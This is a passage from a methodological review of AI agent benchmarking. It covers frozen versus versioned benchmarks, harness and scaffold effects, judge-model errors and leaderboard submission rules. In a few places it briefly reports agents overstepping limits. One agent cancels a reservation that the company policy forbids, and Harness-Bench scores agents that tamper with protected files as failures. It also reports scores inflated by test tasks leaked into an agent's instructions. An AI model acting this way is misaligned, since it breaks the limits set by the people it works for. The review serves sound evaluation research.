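Part of this large improvement comes from how Zeng and Papailiopoulos count errors. They include each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. When ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores are revealed, ten errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the remaining 11. The figure of 0.5 is therefore the smallest error on a hidden score, not a typical one. The zeros matter much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its error falls more slowly. Reporting errors on the hidden scores alone would remove this problem.

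The test also provides little evidence about the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend running, because it revealed scores at random. They report a median error of 3.9 points for these five, but they measured it on the same table of scores they used to choose the benchmarks. They advise repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their 84 models into three groups by age and predicted the newest group's scores from each of the other two. Predictions from the middle group had lower errors than those from the oldest. The researchers repeated their comparison of prediction methods in August 2026, after their table had grown to 129 models and 253 benchmarks. The configuration they had adopted in May had the lowest median error of the 329 they compared, at 4.4 points. This is a weak test because the larger table is an update of the earlier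 one, but it suggests that a general method may stay useful for longer than a particular list of benchmarks.

### What a freeze has to record

These tests were possible because the researchers could tell old systems from new ones and reconstruct how each score was produced. Benchmark developers can make such tests easier by recording this information from the start.

*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tests agents that work through OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model access to files, a browser, messages and other tools. The full benchmark has 102 tasks and can change over time. Xiao also froze a separate set of 68 office-style tasks, along with the format of the answers, and put the date 11 May 2026 in the set's name. Xiao had tried candidate tasks on six models and mostly kept those on which the models disagreed or their scores varied widely.

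Every result must identify the model, the version of the agent software, and the version of the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. It must also include the rules for time limits and retries, and hashes of the code that checks and scores the answers. Xiao keeps failed runs in the record so that readers can distinguish an agent that did badly from one whose provider had an outage. The release plan also calls for publishing tasks in stages, labeling how exposed each task has been, and recording repairs and retired tasks.

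Combining these records with the problems found in other benchmarks gives a list of what later testers need:

| Record | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Freeze date and each system's release date | Whether a system is really newer than the benchmark |
| Models used for screening, and the cut-off | Whether a new system is related to those that shaped the tasks |
| Hashes of the tasks and scoring code | Whether anyone has changed them |
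| Versions and settings of the agent software | Whether old and new systems worked under the same conditions |
| Failed and repeated runs | Whether a low score reflects the agent or a technical fault |
| Repairs and withdrawals, with reasons | Which scores are still comparable |
| Who could see the tasks, and when | Whether a new system may have trained on leaked answers |

Missing records can make a change in scoring look like a change in ability. The Open LLM Leaderboard used three versions of its mathematics scoring program during its second edition, so a newer model might have got a higher score only because a newer version was used to grade it. Smola therefore removed all seven mathematics measures from the main comparison of old and new models. From Epoch AI's collection, he removed benchmarks that did not yet exist at the dividing date, since using them would have let later information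 influence the selection.

A hash also doesn't show when the authors finalised a file unless it was published with a reliable date, and it has to cover the program that produces the published scores. For a time, the program behind OpenTWBench's leaderboard departed from the stated procedure by trying to guess the meaning of answers outside the required format instead of counting them as wrong. As a result, a model that used the format on 6% of examination questions ranked two places above one that used it on 95%. When Huang and colleagues corrected the program, 49 of the 215 published scores changed by more than ten points. A hash of the written procedure would not have revealed the error.

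### The case against freezing

The main argument against freezing a benchmark is that its mistakes stay in place and keep producing wrong scores. Authors rarely find all the broken tasks before release, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed. Maintainers of a live benchmark can repair a task as soon as someone reports a problem.

Huang and colleagues built their text-only benchmark from examination questions, some of which refer to a picture. An automatic filter removed 6,113 of these, and the researchers considered the problem solved. After the release, they looked into subjects with low scores and found more, such as a question about the muscle marked with an asterisk. They then reviewed all 148 subjects and withdrew another 2,180 questions, mostly for the same reason. These were less than 1% of the 255,854 published questions, so they have little effect on an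 overall score, but 277 of them were in dentistry.

They explain that their first check missed these questions because they had examined only the ones the filter deleted. This let them find good questions removed by mistake. Nothing marked the bad questions that the filter had let through, so finding those meant rereading the remaining questions.

Such faults matter more in tests of later, more capable systems than in the original tests, because they account for a larger share of the failures. If a frozen benchmark has 100 tasks and five are impossible to pass, those five make up 10% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. An agent that scores 95% has passed every task that can be passed, though it may appear to have reached the limit of its ability.

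But constant repair makes scores harder to compare. If a leaderboard's tasks change every week, agents tested in March and June face different tasks, and some of the improvement between them may come from the repairs. Authors could also unintentionally favour newer systems. If they inspect only the tasks that the latest agent fails, they will miss tests that are too lenient, and each repair can only help that agent. Reviewing all the tasks, or a random sample, avoids this bias.

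Versioned releases are a compromise in which a benchmark's developers leave each version unchanged, collect its known faults, and correct them in the next version while keeping the old one available. Anyone can then run the same analysis on both versions to measure how much the corrections affect the results.

Smola did this with a table of results from nine leaderboards. After submitting his paper, he found that his download program had sometimes saved the wrong file. The correction filled in eight missing scores and changed none of the others. He released the old and new tables together, so readers can see that the error hardly affected the conclusion. The main measure of accuracy changed from 0.619 to 0.614.

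Smola handled faults in another table differently. The download program had missed 1,640 models' results on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and had lost 16 more because their folder names differed only in capitalisation. He described these faults but only removed two nearly empty rows, because he had already frozen the table for the submission. The remaining 5,452 models are plenty for his purpose, but the decision would be harder to defend if the missing models were the ones under test.

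Withdrawing a task is much cheaper than rewriting it or changing its environment. After a withdrawal, authors can recalculate every old score from the stored results, provided they kept the result for each task. Huang and colleagues published their list of withdrawn questions, so others can recalculate scores too. After a rewrite or a change of environment, the old systems have to attempt the task again, which is expensive for agents. Ndzomga gives a median cost of $163 for running one agent on just 50 SWE-bench tasks, and a maximum of $2,829 for one run on GAIA. A new run may also be impossible, because a company may have withdrawn the old model by then.

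Versions help less when the screening itself becomes outdated. OpenTWBench includes difficulty data for each question, so others can use newer models to select a harder set without writing new questions. But the new set would be biased against those newer models, just as the first was against the original seven. Each new selection therefore needs its own test on systems released afterwards. If authors release versions too often, no single version will be tried on enough later systems for a convincing test.

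## Testing results in setups the authors did not choose

Outsiders can test a benchmark without new systems by grading existing work differently or by having the same models redo the tasks under different conditions. These two changes test different claims, and an outside contributor may make both at once.

### Changing the scoring or changing the work

An agent might reproduce a scientific result and report 0.8312, but fail because the answer key has 0.83 and the grader rejects anything else. Accepting both answers would change the evaluator configuration. The agent might also reach a five-minute time limit while it is still installing software, and giving it an hour would change the run setup. A leaderboard counts both cases as failures, so evaluators can tell which change would help only by reading the log of the run.

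A new evaluator can usually grade stored outputs, so any difference in scores comes from the grading. The exception is an agent whose behaviour depends on the evaluator, since it may submit something different under a new one. A new run setup always requires new attempts, so the difference in scores is then partly due to chance.

### Four ways of scoring the same conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how much the evaluator matters on tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and can change records in a database. Im used 90 airline and retail tasks, two models (GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini), four levels of safeguards against improper changes, and three repetitions, which makes 2,160 conversations. Four evaluators scored them all:

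- Native scoring, which comes with the benchmark, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions.
- The same judge model reads the company policy as well.
- The "boundary evaluator" is a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

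In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed this conversation, but native scoring failed it because the reservation should still have been in the database.

Native scoring and the judge without the policy gave the same verdict on 56.2% of conversations, hardly better than the 53% expected by chance. The chance figure follows from their pass rates, which were 96% for the judge and 53% for native scoring. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was the more lenient of the two. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed.

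When Im ran the judge twice on each conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. An evaluator that passes almost everything would repeat about 90% of its verdicts by chance. The judge's rate was higher, so its leniency is consistent and running it again would not reveal the problem.

Because disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is right, Im and a colleague from the same organisation labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then resolved the differences between their labels. The table shows how often each evaluator matched their labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

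| Evaluator | Handled the task correctly | Followed the policy | Made the right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Native scoring came closest to the human labels on the task and on changes to data. On policy, no evaluator did better than answering "yes" every time. The human labels are also least certain on policy, because the annotators still disagreed on about a quarter of the conversations after agreeing on a narrower definition.

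The sample included 11 forbidden changes to the database. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it could see the policy, while the boundary evaluator caught them all. But Im counted a change only if the answer key didn't call for it, and the boundary evaluator flags every such change, so it could not have missed one. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Native scoring failed 40 of these, the boundary evaluator 24, and the judge between six and nine, depending on what it could read.

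A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked 34 of the 53 as failures. With the policy, it marked 51 as failures, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had found fully correct.

If an outside evaluator contradicts a benchmark's own scoring, the outside evaluator may be wrong, so someone needs to check a sample by hand before treating the contradiction as evidence against the benchmark. Im's study includes only two models, so it can't show how much a leaderboard would change, but a judge that passes 96% of attempts leaves little room for agents' scores to differ.

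### The same models in seven harnesses

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on the same 274 work tasks, such as updating business records or repairing software, and kept the scoring fixed. Scripts check the files and records the agent leaves behind. Each task has three to seven parts with set weights. In one task, an agent that cleans sales data correctly but gets the report wrong loses 0.21 and scores 0.79. An agent that tampers with protected files or discloses sensitive data scores zero.

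| Model | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 69.5 (Codex) | 5.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

For nine of the ten models, all except Qwen, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. No harness was best for every model.

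These gaps are large compared with the differences between most of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six harnesses, but Kimi-K3 ranked ninth in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode. The correlation (rho) between model rankings averages 0.64 across all pairs of harnesses and ranges from 0.37 (Codex and Nanobot) to 0.99 (OpenClaw and Goose), so a ranking from one harness only moderately predicts the ranking in another. Ndzomga's leave-one-scaffold-out correlations were higher, but that test was easier because each agent's score on the chosen tasks already reflected its new scaffold.

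Some of the reordering is luck, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination once and eight of the models have similar scores. They also chose each model's best harness using some of the tasks and tested that choice on the others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, although it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. Most of the apparent advantages of one good harness over another for a particular model did not carry over to new tasks. A gap as large as Qwen's is much harder to explain by luck.

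### How an outside scaffold changed the verdict on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. In each of its 45 tasks, the agent is given a paper's code and data and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Some of the benchmark's authors also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which used CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark.

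In late November 2025, HAL reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one scaffold the team had built, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. In the team's other scaffold, a general-purpose one, the new model scored 33%, according to HAL's results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

The team reversed this conclusion within days. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, had run the model in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, where it scored 78%.

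Carlini also found grading errors. The team had set the accepted range for each numerical answer by running the paper's code three times. If all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number and rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. After checking by hand, the team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed a task whose data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

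The new scaffold thus added 36 points and the grading corrections 17. (The published counts don't quite match the final score. A score of 78% is 35 tasks, and adding eight gives 43, which would be 98% of the remaining 44 tasks. The figure of 95% fits 43 of the original 45.)

This split depends on the order of the changes. The team reported corrected grades for the Claude Code run but not for the CORE-Agent run. If some of CORE-Agent's failures were also grading errors, the scaffold's real contribution was less than 36 points.

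Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later ran both scaffolds on a corrected version of the benchmark. They had found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could answer without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, so the corrected version has 39.

| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Original grading | After manual corrections | Corrected benchmark |
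|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | not reported | 82% |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% | 90% |

The gap between the scaffolds shrank from 36 points to eight, a difference of three tasks. The tasks had changed, and the settings may have too. On the corrected benchmark, CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Claude Code had 45 minutes, but Claude Code used extended reasoning and CORE-Agent didn't. Even so, the result suggests that faults in the benchmark accounted for some of the original 36-point gap.

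The shortcuts also cast doubt on the 95% score. The manual corrections in 2025 covered correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, so they could only raise the score. They did not catch correct answers that agents reached without doing the work. In one task, for example, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default colour order. Both kinds of fault were hard to notice when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored about 20% and often got stuck installing software.

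HAL also tested other Claude models in both scaffolds, using the original grading. The table combines Kapoor's figures with figures from HAL's *Claude Code* results page.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 fell from first with CORE-Agent to last with Claude Code, and the rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is −0.4. That figure is very uncertain because it covers only four models, but anyone planning to use Claude Code would have made a mistake by choosing between these models based on the CORE-Agent ranking.

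Kapoor suggests two possible reasons for Opus 4.5's large gain. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Later results don't fit the second explanation well. On the corrected benchmark, Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. GPT-5.4, however, solved only 51% in CORE-Agent, compared with 95% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

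A developer's own scaffold isn't always better. The evaluation group METR estimates models' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own scaffolds when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. So the advantage Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench did not extend to METR's tasks.

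Identifying a setup requires the scaffold's version as well as its name. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in version 0.130.0. In the later version, it ran fewer commands and wrote about a quarter as much text.

### Holding out a model family or a scaffold

The CORE-Bench comparison was unplanned, but *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test designed to check whether benchmarks built with one company's models work for another's. The team made coding benchmarks for five groups of developers at Meta. To build a benchmark, an AI agent selects past code changes as tasks and runs four Claude models on them. It accepts the benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise it revises the benchmark, usually by selecting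 different tasks, and tries again.

This procedure could produce benchmarks that fit the peculiarities of those Claude models. To check, Shahidi and colleagues froze the selection rules, instructions, grader and pass mark, then drew new tasks. They predicted that GPT-5.5 would do better than the older GPT-5.4, then ran both on the new tasks in a different harness. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gap of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). GPT-5.5 led on four of the five benchmarks. It trailed by 4.8 points on the fifth, but that benchmark had only 42 tasks, and the models' results differed on just four of them.

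Part of the gap came from runs that produced no output, which were more common for GPT-5.4. On the tasks where both models produced a patch, the gap was 3.9 points. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so its grades may have been biased towards its own work. Shahidi and colleagues compared its grades with those of Claude Opus 4.8 on two similar benchmarks. The Claude grader gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents in the same order, which makes such bias less likely.

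The two graders agreed on the order far better than Im's results would suggest, probably because both compared a patch with the original developers' patch, whereas Im's judge and native scoring used different information. Replacing one model with another in the same role is a mild test of an evaluator, so when judging AuditRepairBench's community evaluators, it matters how much their methods differ.

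Benchmark Factory's main result covers one pair of models from one company. Both models ran in the same harness, so the test shows that the benchmarks can rank this pair outside the original setup, but not that the ranking would hold in a third harness. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the tasks contain Meta's private code.

A smaller rerun was less successful. In October 2026, Shahidi and colleagues tested one of the benchmarks on 52 new tasks, with a newer top model and a newer harness. The Claude models ranked in the expected order by average grade, but only three of the five required gaps reached five points, so the benchmark would have failed its own acceptance rule. The shortfall may be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

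Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, tested the effects of an unfamiliar model and an unfamiliar scaffold separately. Their method predicts from an agent's early steps whether it will pass a task, and saves money by stopping the run once the prediction is confident enough. The predictor learns from other agents' runs. They tested it on 37 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench, twice for each combination, once trained without any runs that used the same model and once without any that used the same scaffold. The table compares the two tests, both at a confidence threshold of 0.85.

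| Measure | Model withheld | Scaffold withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted successes that were correct | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Predicted failures that were correct | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Steps saved | 35.4% | 17.7% |
| Average error in an agent's pass rate | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

With an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictor was confident less often and its predictions of success were less reliable. Its average error was still smaller, because it stopped fewer runs and so had fewer chances to be wrong. Shi and colleagues explain that the predictor relies on the timing of events in a run, such as file edits and feedback, and that this timing depends on the scaffold. Methods that use only final scores may not have this weakness.

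The resulting rankings stayed close to the true ones, with a rho of 0.959 when the model was unfamiliar and 0.994 when the scaffold was. For these rankings, Shi and colleagues used only predictions of failure, which stopped about 19% of runs in the first case and 11% in the second. The other runs finished normally, so most results in both rankings were real outcomes, and the higher rho for unfamiliar scaffolds doesn't mean that new scaffolds are easy to predict.

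### Rules for accepting outside results

A contributed result is hard to interpret if the organisers don't know what the contributor changed. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it at the top of the leaderboard. The organisers then noticed that the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when the limit for most was five minutes. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged.

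The organisers believed the company had acted in good faith, but they removed the score and asked for a new run with the correct limits. OB-1 then returned to first place. The organisers also clarified their documentation, introduced a checklist for approving submissions, and planned an optional check for agents that others can rerun.

The 30-minute results could have helped test whether the ranking holds when agents have more time, but only if the other agents had also received 30 minutes. Organisers can accept such results if they list them separately and give several systems the same new limit.

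Contributors should disclose the details that ClawProBench requires, along with token limits, tools and any changes to the grading. Even honest contributors may not know all of these details. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the provider Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Contributors should therefore also record the provider and date of each run.

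Rerunning a submission can reveal undisclosed changes, but it will reproduce any fault built into the agent. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models with an example agent from the official code of TAU-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They then found from the logs that the agent's instructions included actual test tasks, and discarded the results. A second run would have given similarly inflated scores, so organisers also need to read some of the logs, including those of successful runs.

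### Why volunteers are not a random sample

Developers usually submit an agent because they expect it to do well. Someone who tried another scaffold on CORE-Bench and got 30% would have had little reason to contact the authors. Volunteered setups can show what a model can achieve with a good scaffold, but their average score doesn't show what a typical user will get.

Reporting only the best result for each model can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally good, each averaging 50% across all reasonable setups, with a standard deviation of five points. Twenty people each try one setup for the popular model, two people do the same for the other, and only the best result for each model reaches the leaderboard. If the scores follow a bell curve, the popular model will show about 59% on average and the other about 53%, solely because more people tried the popular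 model.

Contributors may also be less independent than they look. Many will start from the authors' example agent and keep its instructions, time limits and retry rules, because this is the easiest way to get a valid result. Anyone who built on TAU-bench's example agent could also have copied the test tasks that had leaked into it. Evaluators built from the authors' template have the same weakness.

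A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the results of *n* setups all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent setups:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten setups with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Organisers can make a contributed sample more informative by asking people to register a setup before running it, and by publishing every valid result, including poor ones. They can also look for setups that nobody has volunteered. Yao and colleagues avoided much of the problem by running every model in every harness, although they still chose which harnesses to include.

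### What a central harness adds

In HAL, one team runs the agents on shared infrastructure, in contrast to an open call. For the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

Testing models in the same scaffold removes one explanation for a difference between them, but the result may not hold in another scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so making either one the standard would have favoured one company. Results also depend on whether the scaffold is special-purpose or general. CORE-Agent beat HAL's general-purpose scaffold in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and a software-repair scaffold beat the general-purpose one in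 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

HAL tested at most two scaffolds on each benchmark and, because of cost, ran most combinations only once. It therefore gives someone checking a benchmark author's result one or two more setups, with better records than most volunteers can offer. It was not an independent check of CORE-Bench, because the HAL and CORE-Bench teams overlapped.

HAL was designed on the assumption that a scaffold would suit different models about equally well. After Carlini's result, Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold, and that the team was considering matching scaffolds to models and asking outsiders for good ones. Testing each model with its best scaffold is closer to testing what a customer would buy, but the models are then no longer compared under the same conditions, and it is harder to tell whether a result is due to the model or the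 scaffold.

A central team can pursue both aims by running outsiders' setups with several models. Carlini's initial result covered only one model, so on its own it could have meant that Claude Code was a better scaffold. HAL's results for the other three models showed that Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code.

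## When systems and evaluators change together

New agents keep arriving on leaderboards, and an organiser may switch to a different evaluator in the same period. A benchmark finding that holds under each change separately can still fail when both happen, because the new evaluator may make mistakes that occur only with the new agents.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two changes gives four cells, each of which tests something different.

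| | Authors' evaluators | Community evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Original systems | Can others reproduce the published result? | Does the result survive a different way of scoring? |
| Later systems | Does the result apply to agents that played no part in building the benchmark? | Does the result survive both changes, as future users will need it to? |

Suppose the authors score patches by running tests, while an outside group uses a judge model that reads the patches. Every system solves half its tasks. The tests misclassify 2% of the original systems' patches and 3% of the later systems'. The judge rejects 5% of correct patches from any system. It accepts 5% of the original systems' incorrect patches, which are visibly incomplete, but 45% of the later systems' incorrect patches, which look finished.

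| Wrong verdicts | Tests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original systems | 2% | 5% |
| Later systems | 3% | 25% |

Changing only the systems adds one percentage point of error, and changing only the evaluator adds three. If these increases added up, changing both would give an error of 6%. The actual error is 25%, and the extra 19 points (25 − 3 − 5 + 2) are the interaction between the two changes.

Pooling the results hides this. The three changed cells have an average error of 11%, the same as if each had an error of 11%, but an organiser would need to respond differently in the two cases. If 45% of the patches come from each of the cells with one change and only 10% from the cell with both, the pooled error falls to about 6%, which makes the failure even harder to see. Contributors also choose which agents to run, so the cells may contain different kinds of agent unless organisers ask everyone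 to score the same ones.

AuditRepairBench doesn't report a separate result for the later systems under the public evaluators. Hu and colleagues scored those systems with evaluators built from their own template, and their pooled correlation of 0.69 can't replace the missing result.

Filling the cell would take many systems, because the interaction estimate combines the errors from all four cells. Suppose each cell has 20 different systems and the expected correlation in the last cell is 0.65. By the standard formula, the observed correlation in that cell would have to fall to about −0.17 for the interaction to be statistically significant. Scoring the same systems with both evaluators would help, because some of the errors would cancel.

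### One judge, 35 agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured an interaction of this kind using public patches from 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All 35 used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, mostly with different language models. Each patch had already passed or failed the benchmark's tests. Li showed judge models the repository's name, the bug report and the patch, but not the test results, and asked whether the patch solved the problem. The main analysis covers three judges because a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through.

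| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Correct patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Agents fail on different tasks, which could explain some of the range. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same tasks. The judges still accepted a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents. The correlation between an agent's pass rate and this adjusted acceptance rate averaged 0.82, and the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents was 21 to 26 points. Stronger agents may write more convincing wrong patches, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

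Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before collecting any verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons. In 32 of them (53%), the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. For a simulated judge whose errors depended only on the task and on whether the patch was correct, about 1% of comparisons showed a detectable difference.

For each comparison, the interaction in the two-by-two design is the gain according to the judge minus the gain according to the tests. When a newer, high-effort configuration replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests but rose by 9.6 points as judged by GPT-6 Sol, giving an interaction of 10 points.

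A judge with the same error rates for both versions would shrink real differences between them, because it would pass some failures and fail some successes in each. In Li's data, this shrinkage took about four points off the newer version's average gain, but errors that varied by version added 6.8, so the judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points. That overstatement is large relative to the true differences, half of which are smaller than five points.

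In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's results showed a clear improvement that the tests did not confirm. Most of these improvements may be real, since the test scores also rose in six of the eight, but the judges made them look more certain than they were. The judges still ranked all 35 agents much as the tests did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79. Good agreement on a whole leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can compare two neighbouring versions.

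An obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old version and use them to correct the new version's score:

corrected pass rate = (judged pass rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here *c* is the share of correct patches that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of failed patches it accepts. Suppose the old version solves 50% of tasks, *c* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.60, so the judge passes 75% of its patches. The new version solves 52%, but its failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 66% of them. The judge then passes 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.66 = 78.48% of its patches, an apparent gain of 3.5 points when the true gain is two. Correcting this figure with the old version's *c* and *f* gives (0.7848 − 0.60)/0.30 = 61.6%. The apparent gain grows to 11.6 points because dividing by 0.30 more than triples the effect of the change in the judge's errors.

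In Li's data, this correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Noise in the estimated error rates explains only part of the increase. For the simulated judge, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

Li later found the same link between ability and false acceptance in eight configurations of the OpenHands agent, with an average correlation of 0.94. This extends the finding to other agent software but not to new tasks, because Li used the same 250 tasks. The tests may also be wrong about some patches. Another model, GPT-5.5, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. It did not dispute results more often for more capable agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the link, but no human has yet reviewed the patches.

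An interaction can arise even when neither evaluator is mistaken. On TAU-bench's retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nine points higher than GPT-4o under the benchmark's check of the final database, but 17.8 points lower under GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The company policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did so about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two successful conversations. The database check does not detect these violations, but GPT-6 Sol cited them in about a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. An organiser has to decide whether the rule matters before calling either ranking wrong.

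Li recommends running the tests on both versions for a random sample of tasks. Adding the judge's verdicts to the sample saves little work. With 80 coding tasks, the verdicts narrowed the average interval for the difference between versions from 14.9 points to 14.2.

### Two models that an average concealed

A predictor trained on some agents can also be overconfident on others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines the kind of predictor that Shi and colleagues use to stop an agent's run early. Using 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, Cao trained the predictor on nine models' runs, applied it to the tenth's, and stopped each run once the predictor was at least 95% confident of success or failure.

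On GPT-5 mini's runs, the predictor's average confidence in success was about 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5 mini succeeds less often than the models used for training, and correcting for this reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 14.2. Over all the models, the corrected gap for predictions of success was only 1.7 points, so the problem was not visible in the average.

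Cao then left out two models at a time and applied the same trained predictor to both, so differences in the predictor's training could not explain differences between the two models' results. The median difference between the two models' gaps was small, 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. But errors were still large in two cases, with a median of 13.8 points for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes and 11.1 for Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures.

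The errors kept the same direction whichever other model Cao left out. This consistency is limited evidence, because each check used the same runs of the affected model and mostly the same training data. Cao also picked these two cases from 20 because their errors were large, so the selection may make the errors look larger than they really are.

A repeat on Terminal-Bench was inconclusive. The predictor was never confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures was 6.2 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 25.6. The ten models were held out without regard to release date, so the audit concerns unfamiliar models rather than later ones. It still supports checking calibration separately for each new model before relying on early stopping.

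### Ability, exposure and descent

When a finding changes on later systems, time itself is rarely the cause. Later systems are usually more capable, and that alone may have made OpenTWBench's difficulty range outdated. Li's results also link the judges' errors to pass rates rather than release dates. Comparing original and later systems with similar pass rates would separate the effect of ability from that of release date. If judges make the same errors on a small new model and an old model that each solve 40% of the tasks, an organiser can expect trouble from stronger systems, whatever their age.

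Models may also have been exposed to published tasks. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OpenGameEval*, using 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for building games. The 46 tasks from October 2025 have no public solutions, while the 38 from April 2026 do. For each model, the researchers subtracted the April pass rate from the October pass rate, then measured how this gap changed between older and newer models from the same company. If newer models had learned the published solutions, they would have gained more on the April tasks and the change would be negative.

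| Model family | Change in the gap (points) |
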